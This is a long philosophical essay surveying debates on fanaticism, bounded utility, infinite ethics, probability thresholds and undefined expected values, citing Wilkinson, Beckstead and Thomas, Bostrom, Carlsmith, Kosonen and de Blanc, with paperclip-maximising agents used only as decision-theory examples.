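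A planner whose utility has a ceiling may still favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that the records of its happy past are forged. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are genuine. Another would help a few people, but only if the past was in fact terrible. If the records are genuine, total utility is already near the ceiling and further benefits add little, so the planner may choose the second policy even though it almost certainly helps nobody.

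If the upper bound on utility is higher, an agent strangely refuses gambles only when the payoffs are larger than anyone will ever face. But it will also take gambles with smaller chances of success. This is why the bounded paperclip agent would give up something for a tiny chance of exotic physics, while Thornley and MacAskill's AI would give up practically nothing. The donor has to decide whether it is worse to make those strange refusals or to chase long shots.

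A ceiling on utility also makes the ranking of gambles depend on their scale. The paperclip agent prefers an even chance of three paperclips to one for certain. If both amounts are multiplied by 10⁵⁶, it prefers the sure amount, which has a utility of 0.5, to the gamble, which has an expected utility of 0.375. Wilkinson finds this absurd when the goods are lives, because a hundredth life is worth as much as any other, unlike a hundredth apple, which may be worth less to someone than the first.

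He argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism faces either this problem or a worse one. Suppose that no payoff at probability ε beats some sure value v. If a payoff at ε does beat some smaller sure value, then multiplying both by the same factor until the smaller value reaches v changes the ranking. Otherwise, even the tiniest sure good beats any payoff at ε. There must then be two probabilities between ε and certainty, as close together as we like, such that a tiny good at the higher probability is at least as good as an astronomical good at the lower one.

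The scale problem seems bearable. A donor can agree that every life adds the same value to the world and still be more cautious when more lives are at stake. Wilkinson would reply that separating the value of outcomes from the choice between gambles in this way needs its own justification. That is true, but many people find caution about large stakes reasonable.

### Lives in ancient Egypt

Suppose the donor's utility is L / (L + K), where L is the number of good lives that ever exist and K is a fixed number. Let b be the number of good lives in ancient Egypt, distant galaxies and everywhere else that the donor can't affect. The research, with a chance p of infinitely many lives, is better than saving one life exactly when

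p > 1 / (b + K + 1).

When K is 10²⁰ and p is 10⁻³⁰, the donor should buy bednets if there are ten billion lives elsewhere, but fund the research if there are 10³¹. The donor would therefore need to know how many people live in other galaxies before deciding how to spend $2,000.

Philosophers have long raised this kind of objection to the view that the best world is the one with the highest average welfare. On that view, whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, so prospective parents should study Egyptology. Beckstead and Thomas add that it is implausible to call lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty trivial just because things once went very well in some remote galaxy.

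A donor can avoid the problem by using the formula that Thornley and MacAskill recommend, 1 − e^(−aL). Extra lives elsewhere then shrink all the differences between options by the same factor, so they never change the ranking. But the formula has no lower bound, so the donor becomes fanatical about avoiding losses instead. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) proves that, given some standard assumptions about gambles and about how good outcomes can offset bad ones, anyone whose rankings never depend on a known, unaffected background must be fanatical about gains or about losses.

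Russell also describes a way to avoid the problem by giving each region of the universe its own upper and lower limits on value. Choices here then don't depend on what happens in a distant galaxy. However, once a galaxy reaches its upper limit, no number of extra lives there could make up for losing many lives in another galaxy.

So far the donor has known what the background contains. If the donor is uncertain enough about the background, stochastic dominance favours the long shot even for a donor who rejects fanaticism. Suppose the choice is between one life for certain and a 1 in 1,000 chance of infinitely many. The sure life brings the world up to a given total only if the rest of the world falls short by one life or less. The long shot can make up any shortfall, but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of working.

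If the uncertainty is wide enough, such near misses are so rare that the long shot gives a better chance than the sure life of reaching any given total. Wilkinson's example is a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. If its width is 1,000 lives, the sure life raises the chance of reaching the middle total by about 0.03 percentage points, and the long shot raises it by 0.05.

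For this to affect Dyson's Wager, with its 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance, our uncertainty about ancient Egypt would need a width of around 10¹⁰⁰ lives, and nobody is nearly that uncertain. Wilkinson cites Christian Tarsney, whose theorem he uses, for the view that uncertainty about life on other planets is enough for probabilities down to one in a billion, and probably much lower. That range would still include some long shots that most people would call fanatical.

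### Digging up the Indus Valley

The uncertain background leads to what Wilkinson considers the most serious objection. Suppose the donor rejects fanaticism, and would not rank the long shot above the sure life if they knew exactly what the rest of the world contained. Suppose also that the only part of the rest of the world they are uncertain about is the Indus Valley civilisation, which lasted from 3300 to 1300 BCE, and that this uncertainty is wide enough for the long shot to stochastically dominate the sure life. The donor could remove the uncertainty by doing years of archaeology.

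Today the donor has to rank the long shot above saving a life for certain. They already know that after the digging they would no longer do so, whatever it turned up. Stochastic dominance rules out adopting that later ranking now, without the digging, even though this knowledge seems to be a reason to do so.

If the donor would choose the sure life after the digging, they also have a reason not to dig. The digging would lead them to a choice they now rank lower, so they might even pay to prevent it. But learning a relevant fact for free before choosing shouldn't make anyone expect to do worse. The fanatic avoids this problem here because they prefer the long shot both before and after the digging.

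Russell replies that fanatics make the same mistake elsewhere. Fanaticism implies that some gambles, like the St Petersburg game, are better than any of their own possible results. Take two independent games like this, A and B, where B pays slightly more than A for any given run of coin tosses. By stochastic dominance, B is better. But once the fanatic learns B's result, which is a finite prize, they would rather have the unplayed game A. They know before B is played that this will happen whatever the result, yet they still have to rank B above A.

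The principle behind the Indus Valley objection therefore rules out fanaticism too, so the objection can't be used to prove fanaticism. Russell's games have infinitely many possible results, but so does the uncertainty about the Indus Valley in Wilkinson's example, so a fanatic can't reject the games on that ground and keep the example.

Russell also has a reply to Beckstead and Thomas's version of the argument about distant galaxies. It seems obvious that if two options are equally good, they remain equally good when the same unaffected gamble takes place far away. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a St Petersburg game creates lives here. It makes no difference whether the game runs on heads or on tails. Now suppose the same game also creates lives in a distant galaxy if the coin lands heads. The total number of lives is then:

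| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | and so on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game here runs on heads | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| Game here runs on tails | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |

Running the game here on tails is now clearly better because of something in another galaxy that the choice doesn't affect. So anyone who accepts stochastic dominance and counts lives equally wherever they are must sometimes let distant events affect their choices, whether or not they are a fanatic.

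In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson responds by limiting the principle to distant events that are statistically independent of the choice. This excludes the example in the table, where both games depend on the same coin, but still covers events in ancient Egypt. Together with stochastic dominance, the limited principle still implies fanaticism. The two also imply nearly all of expected value theory, which rules out almost any aversion to risk. A donor who accepts stochastic dominance but would rather save ten lives for certain than take an even chance of saving 21 therefore has to reject the limited principle.

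The best reason for the limited principle is that whatever the donor learns about an independent background, she still faces the same two options, with a fixed amount added to both. In Russell's example, each result of B gives the fanatic a new comparison. This difference gives Wilkinson's principle a justification beyond convenience. But a critic who initially thought moderate caution was reasonable now has a good reason to doubt that it is. Russell thinks all the consistent views are very strange, and says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true.

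### Intuition, short lives and doubt

Many people reject fanaticism simply because it seems absurd. *Against being fanatical* (Birnbaum 2025) defends letting such judgements about cases outweigh the simplicity of a theory. Wilkinson replies that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These results show that people wrongly ignore chances of 1%, so there is good reason to distrust a feeling that a 1 in 10,000 chance is negligible. They are much weaker evidence that it is a mistake to ignore a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

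Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that nobody can follow the intuition in every case. A critic might hold that saving one extra life for certain is always better than any change that has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of mattering. Suppose this critic starts with a guaranteed utopia and is offered a series of trades. Each trade moves a thousandth of the probability from utopia to a hellish future and saves one extra life whatever happens. The critic's rule counts every trade as an improvement, but after a thousand of them the hellish future is certain, with a thousand extra lives saved.

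A bounded utility function avoids this trap because it breaks the critic's rule in some cases, as it did for the donor with 10³¹ lives elsewhere. Tarsney's result doesn't establish fanaticism, and he needs more contentious premises to derive a weak version of it.

The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) gives a more relaxed response to Beckstead and Thomas. It argues that people managed without formal decision theory for most of history, so they can set it aside when huge values lead to paradox. That would work for the donor in Dyson's Wager, where nearly everyone agrees on what feels right. It is less helpful for a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, where people disagree and want to know whether formal decision theory is still reliable.

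Wilkinson reports Bradley Monton's objection that we live only once. The usual case for maximising expected value is that wins and losses even out over many gambles, but nobody lives long enough for that to happen with tiny probabilities. Wilkinson accepts that this has force when people choose for their own benefit. But he replies that morality is concerned with how the whole world goes, and countless people are making choices, so even fanatical gambles will eventually succeed.

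At the odds in Dyson's Wager, this reply requires far more people than exist. If eight billion donors each took an independent gamble at 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ every second for a billion years, the chance of even one success would be about 1 in 10⁷⁴. Wilkinson notes that the world may contain infinitely many decision-makers, which would be enough. But the donors' gambles aren't independent, because if the universe has the wrong structure for endless computation, everyone in it who bets on positronium loses.

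Some defenders of fanaticism argue that a donor should act on it even if they think it is almost certainly false. *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* considers someone who gives it a 1 in 10 billion chance of being true. For that person, the research still has a 1 in 10¹¹⁰ chance of producing infinitely many lives that count in full, which is enough for an unbounded maximiser to choose it over bednets.

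Beckstead and Thomas state the assumptions behind this kind of argument more carefully. Suppose someone treats moral doubts like any other uncertainty, and always prefers one option to another if at least one theory they find possible ranks it higher and none ranks it lower. Their utility then has to be a weighted sum of the utilities in all those theories, and if one term is unbounded, so is the sum. The donor can avoid this by acting on whichever theory they find most credible, as some philosophers recommend. The argument implies that a theory the donor considers almost certainly false should determine every choice, which is at least as good a reason to doubt the argument's assumptions as to become a fanatic.

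### What a fanatic would fund

Even a fanatic needn't give to the positronium charity, partly because physics limits the payoff. If dark energy is constant, endless computation is impossible. By Dyson's estimates, all the mass and energy in the reachable universe, used at the minimum temperature, would then support roughly 10⁹⁰ human lifetimes. A 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of that has an expected value of one ten-billionth of a life, so expected value theory strongly favors the bednets. The case for the research depends entirely on the possibility of a payoff that is infinite, or at least far larger than the known universe could provide.

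If infinite payoffs are possible, the bednets might lead to one too. A child who survives malaria might help to bring about a civilisation that lasts forever. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless agent who accepts one further plausible principle will always choose the higher probability of a given infinite payoff, however much finite value that means giving up. Such a donor would have to compare how much each charity raises that probability. The donor in Dyson's Wager doesn't face this comparison, because the case is set up so that only the research could have an infinite payoff, and it succeeds only with the donor's $2,000.

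Outside the thought experiment, positronium research can wait, because nobody will need it until the universe is enormously older, and later scientists will know far more physics. But the civilisation that would do the research and use the results could be lost in the meantime. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that the best way to promote infinite payoffs may be to help our descendants survive and flourish, which would be good even if only finite payoffs are possible. So a fanatic with $2,000 might well give it to an organisation that works to prevent human extinction rather than to either of Wilkinson's charities.

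They find the fanatic's reasons troubling even when the choices are sensible. The fanatic would want to prevent climate change mainly because doing so slightly raises the chance that someone eventually finds a way to create infinite value, and the harm to future generations would be a minor consideration. A fanatic who bought bednets would do so for much the same reason, and the child's own life would hardly count.

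The overlap with ordinary good causes may not last. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are very confident, correctly, that an infinite payoff is impossible. They can use their resources to build a wonderful but finite utopia or to look for an infinite payoff. They no longer have to choose between funding survival and funding the research, and they have no reason to wait for better scientists. If they care about infinite payoffs as a fanatic does, they would probably put nearly everything into the search and continue until they were certain it would fail.

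## A research council that ignores infinite or very unlikely payoffs

One way to avoid an endless search for infinite payoffs is to leave them out of the calculation. In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) calls this policy "infinity shades" and tests it on a council that funds basic research.

Two groups of physicists apply to the council for funding. The Oxford Group wants to explore a theory on which the world is infinite and contains infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones. The Cambridge Group wants to study a theory on which the world is finite. The council believes its money does more good if the theory it funds is true, and on all ordinary grounds it finds the Oxford application slightly stronger. But the shades make it ignore every infinite world, and funding Oxford would do the most good in those worlds, so it funds Cambridge.

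Ignoring infinite worlds can reverse the council's ranking of two grant applications. Suppose Oxford's theory implies that the world is infinite and Cambridge's implies that it is finite. The council gives Oxford's theory a 55% chance of being true and Cambridge's 45%, and a grant is worth 100 if the theory is true and 10 if it is false. Oxford's application then has an expected value of 59.5 and Cambridge's 50.5. If the council ignores the possibility of an infinite world, it values Oxford's application at 10 and Cambridge's at 100. It would assign those same values even if it were 99.9999% sure that Oxford was right.

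The grant does only a finite amount of good whether the world is finite or infinite, so no infinite payoff is at stake. By ignoring the possibility that the world is infinite, the council discards what it knows about physics. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, makes a similar objection: excluding a possible state of the world from a decision distorts the value of every act that the state bears on, and the agent will refuse any bet on that state. This council, for example, wouldn't spend a penny on a ticket that pays a million pounds if the world is infinite.

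Bostrom considers the shades because infinite worlds are a serious problem for anyone who ranks actions by the total value of the world. If the world already contains infinite good and infinite bad, adding a finite amount to either changes neither total, so feeding the starving and committing genocide are ranked as equally good. Bostrom thinks current cosmology makes such a world likely, and even a small credence in it is enough to cause the problem.

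A narrower version of the shades ignores only infinite value that the agent might cause. The council could then fund Oxford, but it would also have to ignore the infinite payoff from research on endless computation or new universes, even if that research had a 90% chance of success. Bostrom accepts that ignoring infinite value is clearly wrong when an action is closely connected to it.

### Putting infinite payoffs first

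Bostrom also examines the opposite policy, the extended decision rule. Let P₊(A) be the probability, if the agent does A, that the world contains infinite good and at most finite bad. Let P₋(A) be the probability of the reverse. The agent then chooses in two steps:

1. Keep the actions for which P₊(A) − P₋(A) is largest.
2. If more than one is left, choose the one with the highest expected value on the assumption that the world is finite.

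The second step is meant to restore ordinary moral judgments. If genocide and feeding the starving tie on the first step, the rule compares them in a finite world, where genocide is worse.

Oxford doesn't necessarily benefit, because its theory describes a world with both infinite good and infinite bad, which counts towards neither probability. If the grants leave both probabilities unchanged, the applications tie in the first step. The second step compares them only on finite worlds, where Cambridge wins again. Oxford can win only if funding it improves the difference in the first step, in which case the ordinary merits of the two applications don't matter.

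Under this rule, any increase in the chance of an infinite payoff outweighs any finite cost. In Bostrom's example, the rule would require an action that raises the chance of infinite good by far less than a billionth of a per cent, even though it is certain to wipe out a million human species. Like Beckstead and Thomas's reckless agent, the council would compare projects only by how much they improve the odds of an infinite payoff.

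Bostrom suggests that the rule might make the study of infinite scenarios a top priority, since even a slight insight from cosmology, theology or philosophy would help an agent choose better actions. But the agent wouldn't necessarily drop everything else, because a fairer, richer and better-educated society might eventually learn more about these scenarios. The council would have to weigh physics research against theology, schools and food aid.

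### Could the rule be harmless in practice?

A defender of the rule might hope that infinite possibilities cancel out. For every story in which a grant leads to infinite good, someone can invent an equally likely one in which it leads to infinite harm. The council could then go back to comparing grants by their finite payoffs.

Bostrom replies that the cancellation would have to be perfect, "down to the nineteenth decimal place and beyond". People's probabilities depend on how simple a hypothesis seems, on loose analogies, on what authorities say and on hunches. It would be almost miraculous if these all offset each other exactly. If they don't, the council has to follow whatever imbalance remains, even if it comes only from a hunch. Exact cancellation seems especially unlikely for physics, because a proposal to extract energy from the vacuum clearly has more to do with unlimited resources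 than a proposal to study soil bacteria does.

Bostrom also suggests that the infinities happen to favour decent behaviour rather than cancelling out. He calls this kind of factual premise an empirical stabilizing assumption. In one version, by far the most likely route to infinite value is that our descendants discover new physics and use it to create infinitely many people in an otherwise finite universe. The best policy today is then whatever most raises the chance that such descendants will exist and use their power well. Ending world hunger probably raises that chance, and genocide probably lowers it. This reasoning works even if the discovery is extremely unlikely, because the council only has to compare one action with another. Shulman also argues for building an advanced civilisation first. In a theological version, God will give everyone eternal life if humanity as a whole behaves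 well enough.

The first assumption is plausible, and it gives the council the same reason the donor has to leave most exotic physics to later generations. But it doesn't limit how much the council may sacrifice. Under the rule, a government would still have to halve everyone's income if this raised the chance of a good infinite future by one part in a trillion.

Bostrom discusses another approach, under which ordinary choices have infinite stakes too. An infinite universe probably contains infinitely many exact copies of the council, all making the same decision. Evidential decision theory counts what a choice is evidence for as well as what it causes, and paying for a vaccine is evidence that infinitely many other councils are paying for it too. The total value of the universe would be infinite either way, so the council would have to compare the average value per region of space. Vaccines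 would then have infinite stakes at far better odds than wormholes. But if larger kinds of infinity count for more, unlikely scenarios that involve them would again determine the council's choice.

In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith (2022) considers this kind of influence the most plausible way to do infinite good. By contrast, he says only that new universes and infinitely powerful computers are hard to rule out completely. He also doubts that such influence would leave our priorities unchanged, because an agent's choices may be correlated with those of very different beings elsewhere.

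### Which infinity?

Carlsmith argues that even someone who gives infinite payoffs absolute priority still has to decide which of them to pursue. He imagines a barely conscious, slightly happy lizard that floats in space forever. Its total happiness is infinite, as is that of an endless utopia. Someone following Bostrom's rule considers only the probability of infinite good, and so would choose a certainty of the lizard over a 99% chance of the utopia.

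Simply adding up the value in each world doesn't work. Suppose a new universe would contain infinitely many people with a welfare of +2 and infinitely many with −1. The total depends on the order in which the council counts them, even if everybody is eventually counted. If the council alternates between happy and unhappy people, the total grows without limit. If it counts three unhappy people after each happy one, the total falls without limit. If it counts two unhappy people after each happy one, the total cycles through 2, 1 and 0 forever.

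Two principles that seem obvious also conflict. Pareto is the principle that if two worlds contain the same people, and one world is better for infinitely many of them and worse for nobody, then that world is better. Agent-neutrality is the principle that two worlds are equally good if their inhabitants can be paired one to one so that both members of each pair have the same welfare. Carlsmith imagines an endless line of people. In one world every fourth person has a good life, and in the other every second person does, including everyone who has one in the first world. The second world is better by Pareto. But each world has infinitely many good lives and infinitely many others, so the pairing is possible, and the worlds are equally good by agent-neutrality.

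Most people who work on this seem to give up agent-neutrality. Doing so may not help a council choose between two designs for a new universe, because the Pareto principle would not rank universes that contain different people.

Carlsmith tentatively favours expansionism, which adds up value outwards from a starting point and ranks higher the world whose running total stays ahead. This gives the intuitive answer about the line of people. But the total depends on how closely value is packed, so moving infinitely many happy planets an inch closer together could outweigh any finite amount of suffering.

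In *A personal update on infinite ethics*, Schmied is more hopeful because of Toby Ord's newer paper, *Evaluating the Infinite*, which uses hyperreal numbers. These include infinite numbers that follow the rules of ordinary arithmetic, so doubling one makes it larger. The utopia can then be worth a billion times as much as the lizard, and the council can weigh a small chance of one against a large chance of the other. But even a tiny fraction of an infinite hyperreal is larger than any finite number, so, as Bostrom points out, infinite payoffs still have absolute priority over finite ones.

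For now, Carlsmith advises helping humanity reach a wise and powerful future and letting our successors deal with infinity. He would be nervous about anyone who quit a job preventing pandemics to help humanity break out of a computer simulation. This seems right, both as a matter of caution and because a council that can't tell which infinite outcome is better doesn't yet know what its research should achieve.

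### Setting a threshold

The council could instead keep the large payoffs in its calculations and ignore outcomes that are too unlikely. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in the 18th century in response to the St Petersburg game. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however large the payoff. Nicholas Smith holds that doing this is rationally permissible but not required.

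Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, compares different versions of the rule and reports where some of its defenders set the threshold:

| | Threshold | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | The chance that a man of 56 dies within a day |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between the chances that a man of 47 and a man of 37 die within a day |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | The chance of about 50 tails in a row |

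All three thresholds would exclude Salamon's 10⁻²⁰ chance of strange physics. A project with a one-in-a-million chance would pass only Monton's, which is about 200 billion times lower than Buffon's. Monton accepts that each person can choose their own threshold. That may be fine for someone's own gambles, but Kosonen thinks it is less reasonable for judging which option is morally better, which a public council has to do for everyone.

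Bostrom objects that no probability threshold works as intended. If it is high, people have to ignore the risk of a nuclear accident. If it is low enough to include a meltdown at a particular reactor, it also includes infinite worlds, which are more likely than that meltdown. This is a good objection to using a threshold to avoid the paralysis that infinite worlds cause, but a much weaker objection to using one for exotic physics. The chance that a grant leads to endless computation is far lower than the chance that the world is infinite, so Monton's threshold can exclude the grant's payoff and still include the meltdown.

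Smith's main argument for the rule is that no practical activity requires infinite precision. A carpenter who cuts a shelf a hundredth of a millimetre too short hasn't made a mistake, and an agent who rounds a tiny probability down to zero needn't have either. But the carpenter can ignore the discrepancy because it hardly affects the shelf. Ignoring a 10⁻¹² chance of saving 10²⁰ lives lowers the expected number of lives saved by a hundred million. As Bostrom says, common sense ignores a possibility when its probability multiplied by its value is small. Smith allows the threshold to vary between decisions, but if it has to fall whenever the payoff rises, it no longer excludes very unlikely outcomes with enormous payoffs.

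### Dividing up the outcomes

The council also has to decide what counts as one outcome. Pruss (2022) describes a lottery that pays K dollars, where K is equally likely to be any whole number from −1 up to some enormous N. The lottery is clearly worth playing, but if N is large enough, every possible result has a probability below the threshold, so a council that treats each result as a separate outcome would ignore them all and have nothing left to evaluate.

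Research often looks like this too. A physics project might lead to any of 5,000 discoveries, each with a chance of 10⁻¹². A council that ignores chances below 10⁻⁹ will ignore them all if it lists them separately, but not if it lists them together as "a major discovery", which has a chance of 5 × 10⁻⁹. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum post, suggests grouping neighbouring outcomes until each group is likely enough to count. That works for Pruss's lottery, where the neighbours of a $500 prize are obvious, but it is harder to say whether wormholes and new universes are neighbours.

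Kosonen considers treating outcomes as the same only if they are equally good. Even then, the simplest version of the rule, which deletes the unlikely outcomes and scales up the rest, can prefer an option that is never better and sometimes worse. Suppose a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and the threshold is an unrealistic 3%:

- Option A pays $10 for 1 to 50, $100 for 51 and nothing otherwise.
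- Option B pays $10 for 1 to 49, $100 for 50 or 51 and nothing otherwise.

B is the same as A except that it pays $90 more if the number is 50. But the rule deletes the $100 prizes from both. A is then worth $10 × 0.50/0.99, or about $5.05, and B is worth $10 × 0.49/0.98, or $5, so the rule ranks A above B.

A better version applies the threshold to the probability of getting at least a given payoff. Both options have a 51% chance of paying at least $10, so both are worth $5.10. B is then preferred because its full expected value is higher. This version also handles Pruss's lottery, because it trims only the very highest prizes. In *More on discounting small probabilities*, Pruss (2022) arrives at a similar fix by rounding very low probabilities to 0 and very high ones to 1, which he finds has exactly the same effect as trimming the highest and lowest utilities.

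However, the better version stops excluding long shots once the council is a little optimistic. Suppose the council already thinks there is a 1% chance that humanity will achieve endless computation by some other route. An outcome that good is then likely enough to count, so a grant that raises its probability by 10⁻²⁰ counts too. The council can avoid this by judging each grant only by the difference it makes compared with doing nothing, but Kosonen notes that it must then sometimes violate stochastic dominance.

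Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities either gives verdicts much like the fanatic's or leads to circular preferences, even if the threshold varies with the context.

### Refusing to find out

A threshold can also give the council a reason to avoid evidence. Suppose the threshold is 10⁻⁹ and the council gives some piece of exotic physics a credence of 10⁻¹². Suppose also that a cheap test would always come out positive if the physics is real, and has a one in a thousand chance of coming out positive overall. A positive result would raise the credence to 10⁻⁹, which is just high enough to count. If the payoff is large enough, the council would then spend its whole budget on that physics.

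Before the test, though, the payoff has an overall chance of at most 10⁻¹², so the council ignores it. It considers only the 1 in 1,000 chance that it will later waste its entire budget. It would therefore refuse even a free test, much as the donor who rejected fanaticism had a reason not to dig in the Indus Valley.

Kosonen proves a similar result for the best versions of the rule. Agents who follow them will sometimes pay to give up a later choice and, whatever happens, end up worse off than they could have been. The council could protect itself by sticking to a plan made in advance, which here means ignoring a positive test. Kosonen finds this untenable because in other cases the same approach would require an agent to accept an almost certain, enormous loss for a small chance of gaining a dollar.

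### A million small grants

The threshold matters most when a large research programme consists of many small decisions. Suppose the council can make a million grants, and each adds 10⁻¹² to the chance of a discovery that would save 10¹⁵ lives. The money for one grant could instead save one life for certain. Under ordinary expected value theory, each grant is worth 1,000 lives, so the council should make them all. Together, the grants give a one-in-a-million chance of success.

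With a threshold of 10⁻⁹, each grant on its own is far too small to count, but the programme as a whole is a thousand times above the threshold. The table gives the value in lives that different versions of the rule assign, if the council has already made all the earlier grants and the discovery has no other chance of happening:

| Version of the rule | 1st grant | 1,000th grant | 1,000,000th grant | Whole programme |
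|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| Ignore a payoff if its total chance is too low | 0 | 1 million | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| Cut off the best and worst billionth of outcomes | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 999 million |
| Ignore a grant if it is too unlikely to make a difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 billion |
| Judge similar grants together | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 billion |

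In the second row, the thousandth grant gets credit for everything the first 999 achieved, because it brings the total chance up to the threshold. But a council that decides one grant at a time never reaches the threshold. Under each of the three versions in the middle of the table, it rejects the first grant, and then every other grant for the same reason. It would have approved the whole programme as a single proposal.

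Kosonen illustrates the same problem with an asteroid about to hit the Earth. Many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it, and together they would very probably succeed. But if the operators all ignore tiny probabilities, none of them will fire their system.

Only the last version handles the million grants properly. Monton and Smith say that an agent should judge relevantly similar choices together, and Kosonen considers extending this to choices made by different agents. Judging the grants together works only if their chances add up, as they would if each grant tested a different idea. If all million grants depended on a single unknown fact with a probability of 10⁻¹², the council would ignore the programme, however large.

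The council must also decide whose choices to count together. It could count only its own grants, or also those of other countries, future generations and perhaps aliens. If the group is too small, it may fail at something a larger group could have achieved. If the group is very large, hardly any probability is small enough to ignore. A hundred billion separate projects, each with Salamon's 10⁻²⁰ chance of success, would have about a 10⁻⁹ chance of at least one success, which reaches the threshold. No research council could fund nearly that many projects, but an AI that controlled the Milky Way could fund about one per star.

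## A learner whose expected values do not exist

A council that sets a threshold can ignore most hypotheses about exotic physics. An ideal learner would instead use a simplicity prior, which gives some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program could express, and less to those that need longer programs. If the learner also has unbounded utility, its expected utilities may not exist, and it then couldn't use them to compare research with anything else.

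The classic example of the problem is the St Petersburg game, which pays $2ⁿ if a coin first lands heads on the nth toss. The game is worth more than any finite sum to someone who values money linearly.

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, conclude that the game has no fair price. Any finite price is too low, but a price worth more than every finite sum is too high, because the game always pays a finite prize and a buyer would be certain to end up worse off.

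A learner can face the same problem without any coins. Suppose hypothesis n has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ and would yield 4ⁿ paperclips if true, so that it adds 2ⁿ to the expected number. The first ten hypotheses add 2,046 paperclips, the first twenty add about 2.1 million, and the total grows without limit. If hypothesis n yielded 1.9ⁿ paperclips instead, it would add 0.95ⁿ, and all the hypotheses together would add 19. The expected value is finite only if the probabilities shrink fast enough to offset the growing payoffs.

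Losses make this worse. If every odd-numbered hypothesis means losing 4ⁿ paperclips instead of gaining them, the running total goes −2, 2, −6, 10, −22 and so on, swinging more widely each time. The expected value is then undefined rather than infinite.

### Payoffs that outgrow their probabilities

Peter de Blanc proved in 2007 that switching to a simplicity prior, which may seem more sensible, doesn't avoid this problem. His paper *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* treats the world as an unknown function that takes a whole number from the agent and returns a whole number. The agent has tried some inputs and is considering a new one. Its hypotheses include every computable function (one that some program can calculate for all inputs) that fits the results so far.

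De Blanc makes two main assumptions. The first is that the probability of each computable hypothesis stays above some positive minimum that a program can calculate from the hypothesis's place in a list of all programs. The second is that the absolute value of the agent's utility is at least as large as some unbounded function that a program can calculate. A simple count of paperclips meets this condition. He proves that, under these assumptions, the expected utility of any new input the agent chooses has no finite value.

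The proof has three steps:

1. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs produces from the new input, leaving out programs that never finish. No computable function f can keep up with B. If one did, someone could write a program that finds its own place in the list, m, and produces f(m) + 1. That program is one of the first m, so B(m) would have to be larger than f(m).
2. Turn each of these record-setting programs into a hypothesis about the world. The hypothesis matches everything the agent has seen, and then, for the new input, gives a result whose utility is at least as large as the program's number.
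3. The minimum probabilities of these hypotheses are computable, so they can't keep shrinking as fast as B grows. Infinitely many of the hypotheses therefore have a probability times payoff of at least 1 in size, and a sum with infinitely many such terms can't settle on a finite total.

Payoffs can grow faster than probabilities shrink. For example, adding another "ten to the power of" to a program might take ten more bits, which would cut its probability about a thousandfold. But it would turn a payoff of V into 10^V, so larger payoffs add more and more to the expected value.

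More evidence doesn't solve the problem, because the hypotheses that cause it all fit whatever the agent has already observed. Even if a physics experiment refutes infinitely many of them, infinitely many more may remain.

In 2009 de Blanc extended the result from single inputs to whole policies. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* considers an agent that acts and observes forever, like AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal AI. If a program can find observations that guarantee utility above any given level, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If the same is true of losses, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

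This later theorem assumes that the agent cares only about what it perceives, which de Blanc admits is questionable. Such an agent is like a person who cares about seeing their family but not about the family itself. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that wants real paperclips to exist whether or not it perceives them, though de Blanc thinks the argument may extend to other goals. That seems likely, since a hypothesis can specify how many paperclips exist as easily as what the agent sees.

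### Research or idleness

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) states the usual rule that an agent may choose an option if no other option has a greater expected value. If the expected values of all the options are infinite, or all are undefined, then none is greater than another, and the rule permits the agent either to build a particle detector or to do nothing. For every hypothesis on which building the detector produces an enormous number of paperclips, there is another on which doing nothing produces an enormous number.

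A learner certain of the known budget would expect between 0 and 10⁵⁶ paperclips from any action, so all its expected values would exist. They no longer exist once it allows for unknown physics with no limit on the payoff. The fourth step of the argument for research requires a small credence in such physics, which the agent multiplies by the payoff. That same credence can leave the agent without expected values to compare.

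People may already be in this position. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, starts with the chance that someone will one day play the Pasadena game, a variant of the St Petersburg game with prizes of 2, −2, 8/3, −4 and so on. The game has no expected value, because the sum that would define it depends on the order in which its terms are added. Any chance that someone will play, however small, also leaves the expected value of the whole future undefined. Wilkinson doesn't rely on this argument, because people might reasonably claim to know that nobody will ever play.

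He finds a model of the distant future more convincing. In it, life spreads to many places, and the expansion of space eventually cuts them off from one another, so no single disaster can reach them all. Each settlement is at least as likely to found another as to die out. Life in these settlements might be good or bad on average. The total value is finite, but huge positive and negative totals are both likely enough to leave the expected value undefined. Expected value theory then can't rank saving a child above doing nothing, or even rate two breakfast cereals as equally good.

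On current physics, the reachable universe has room for only finitely many settlements. Wilkinson accepts that endless growth, whether through space or by making baby universes, may be impossible. But we don't know that it is, and even a small probability that his model is correct is enough to cause the problem.

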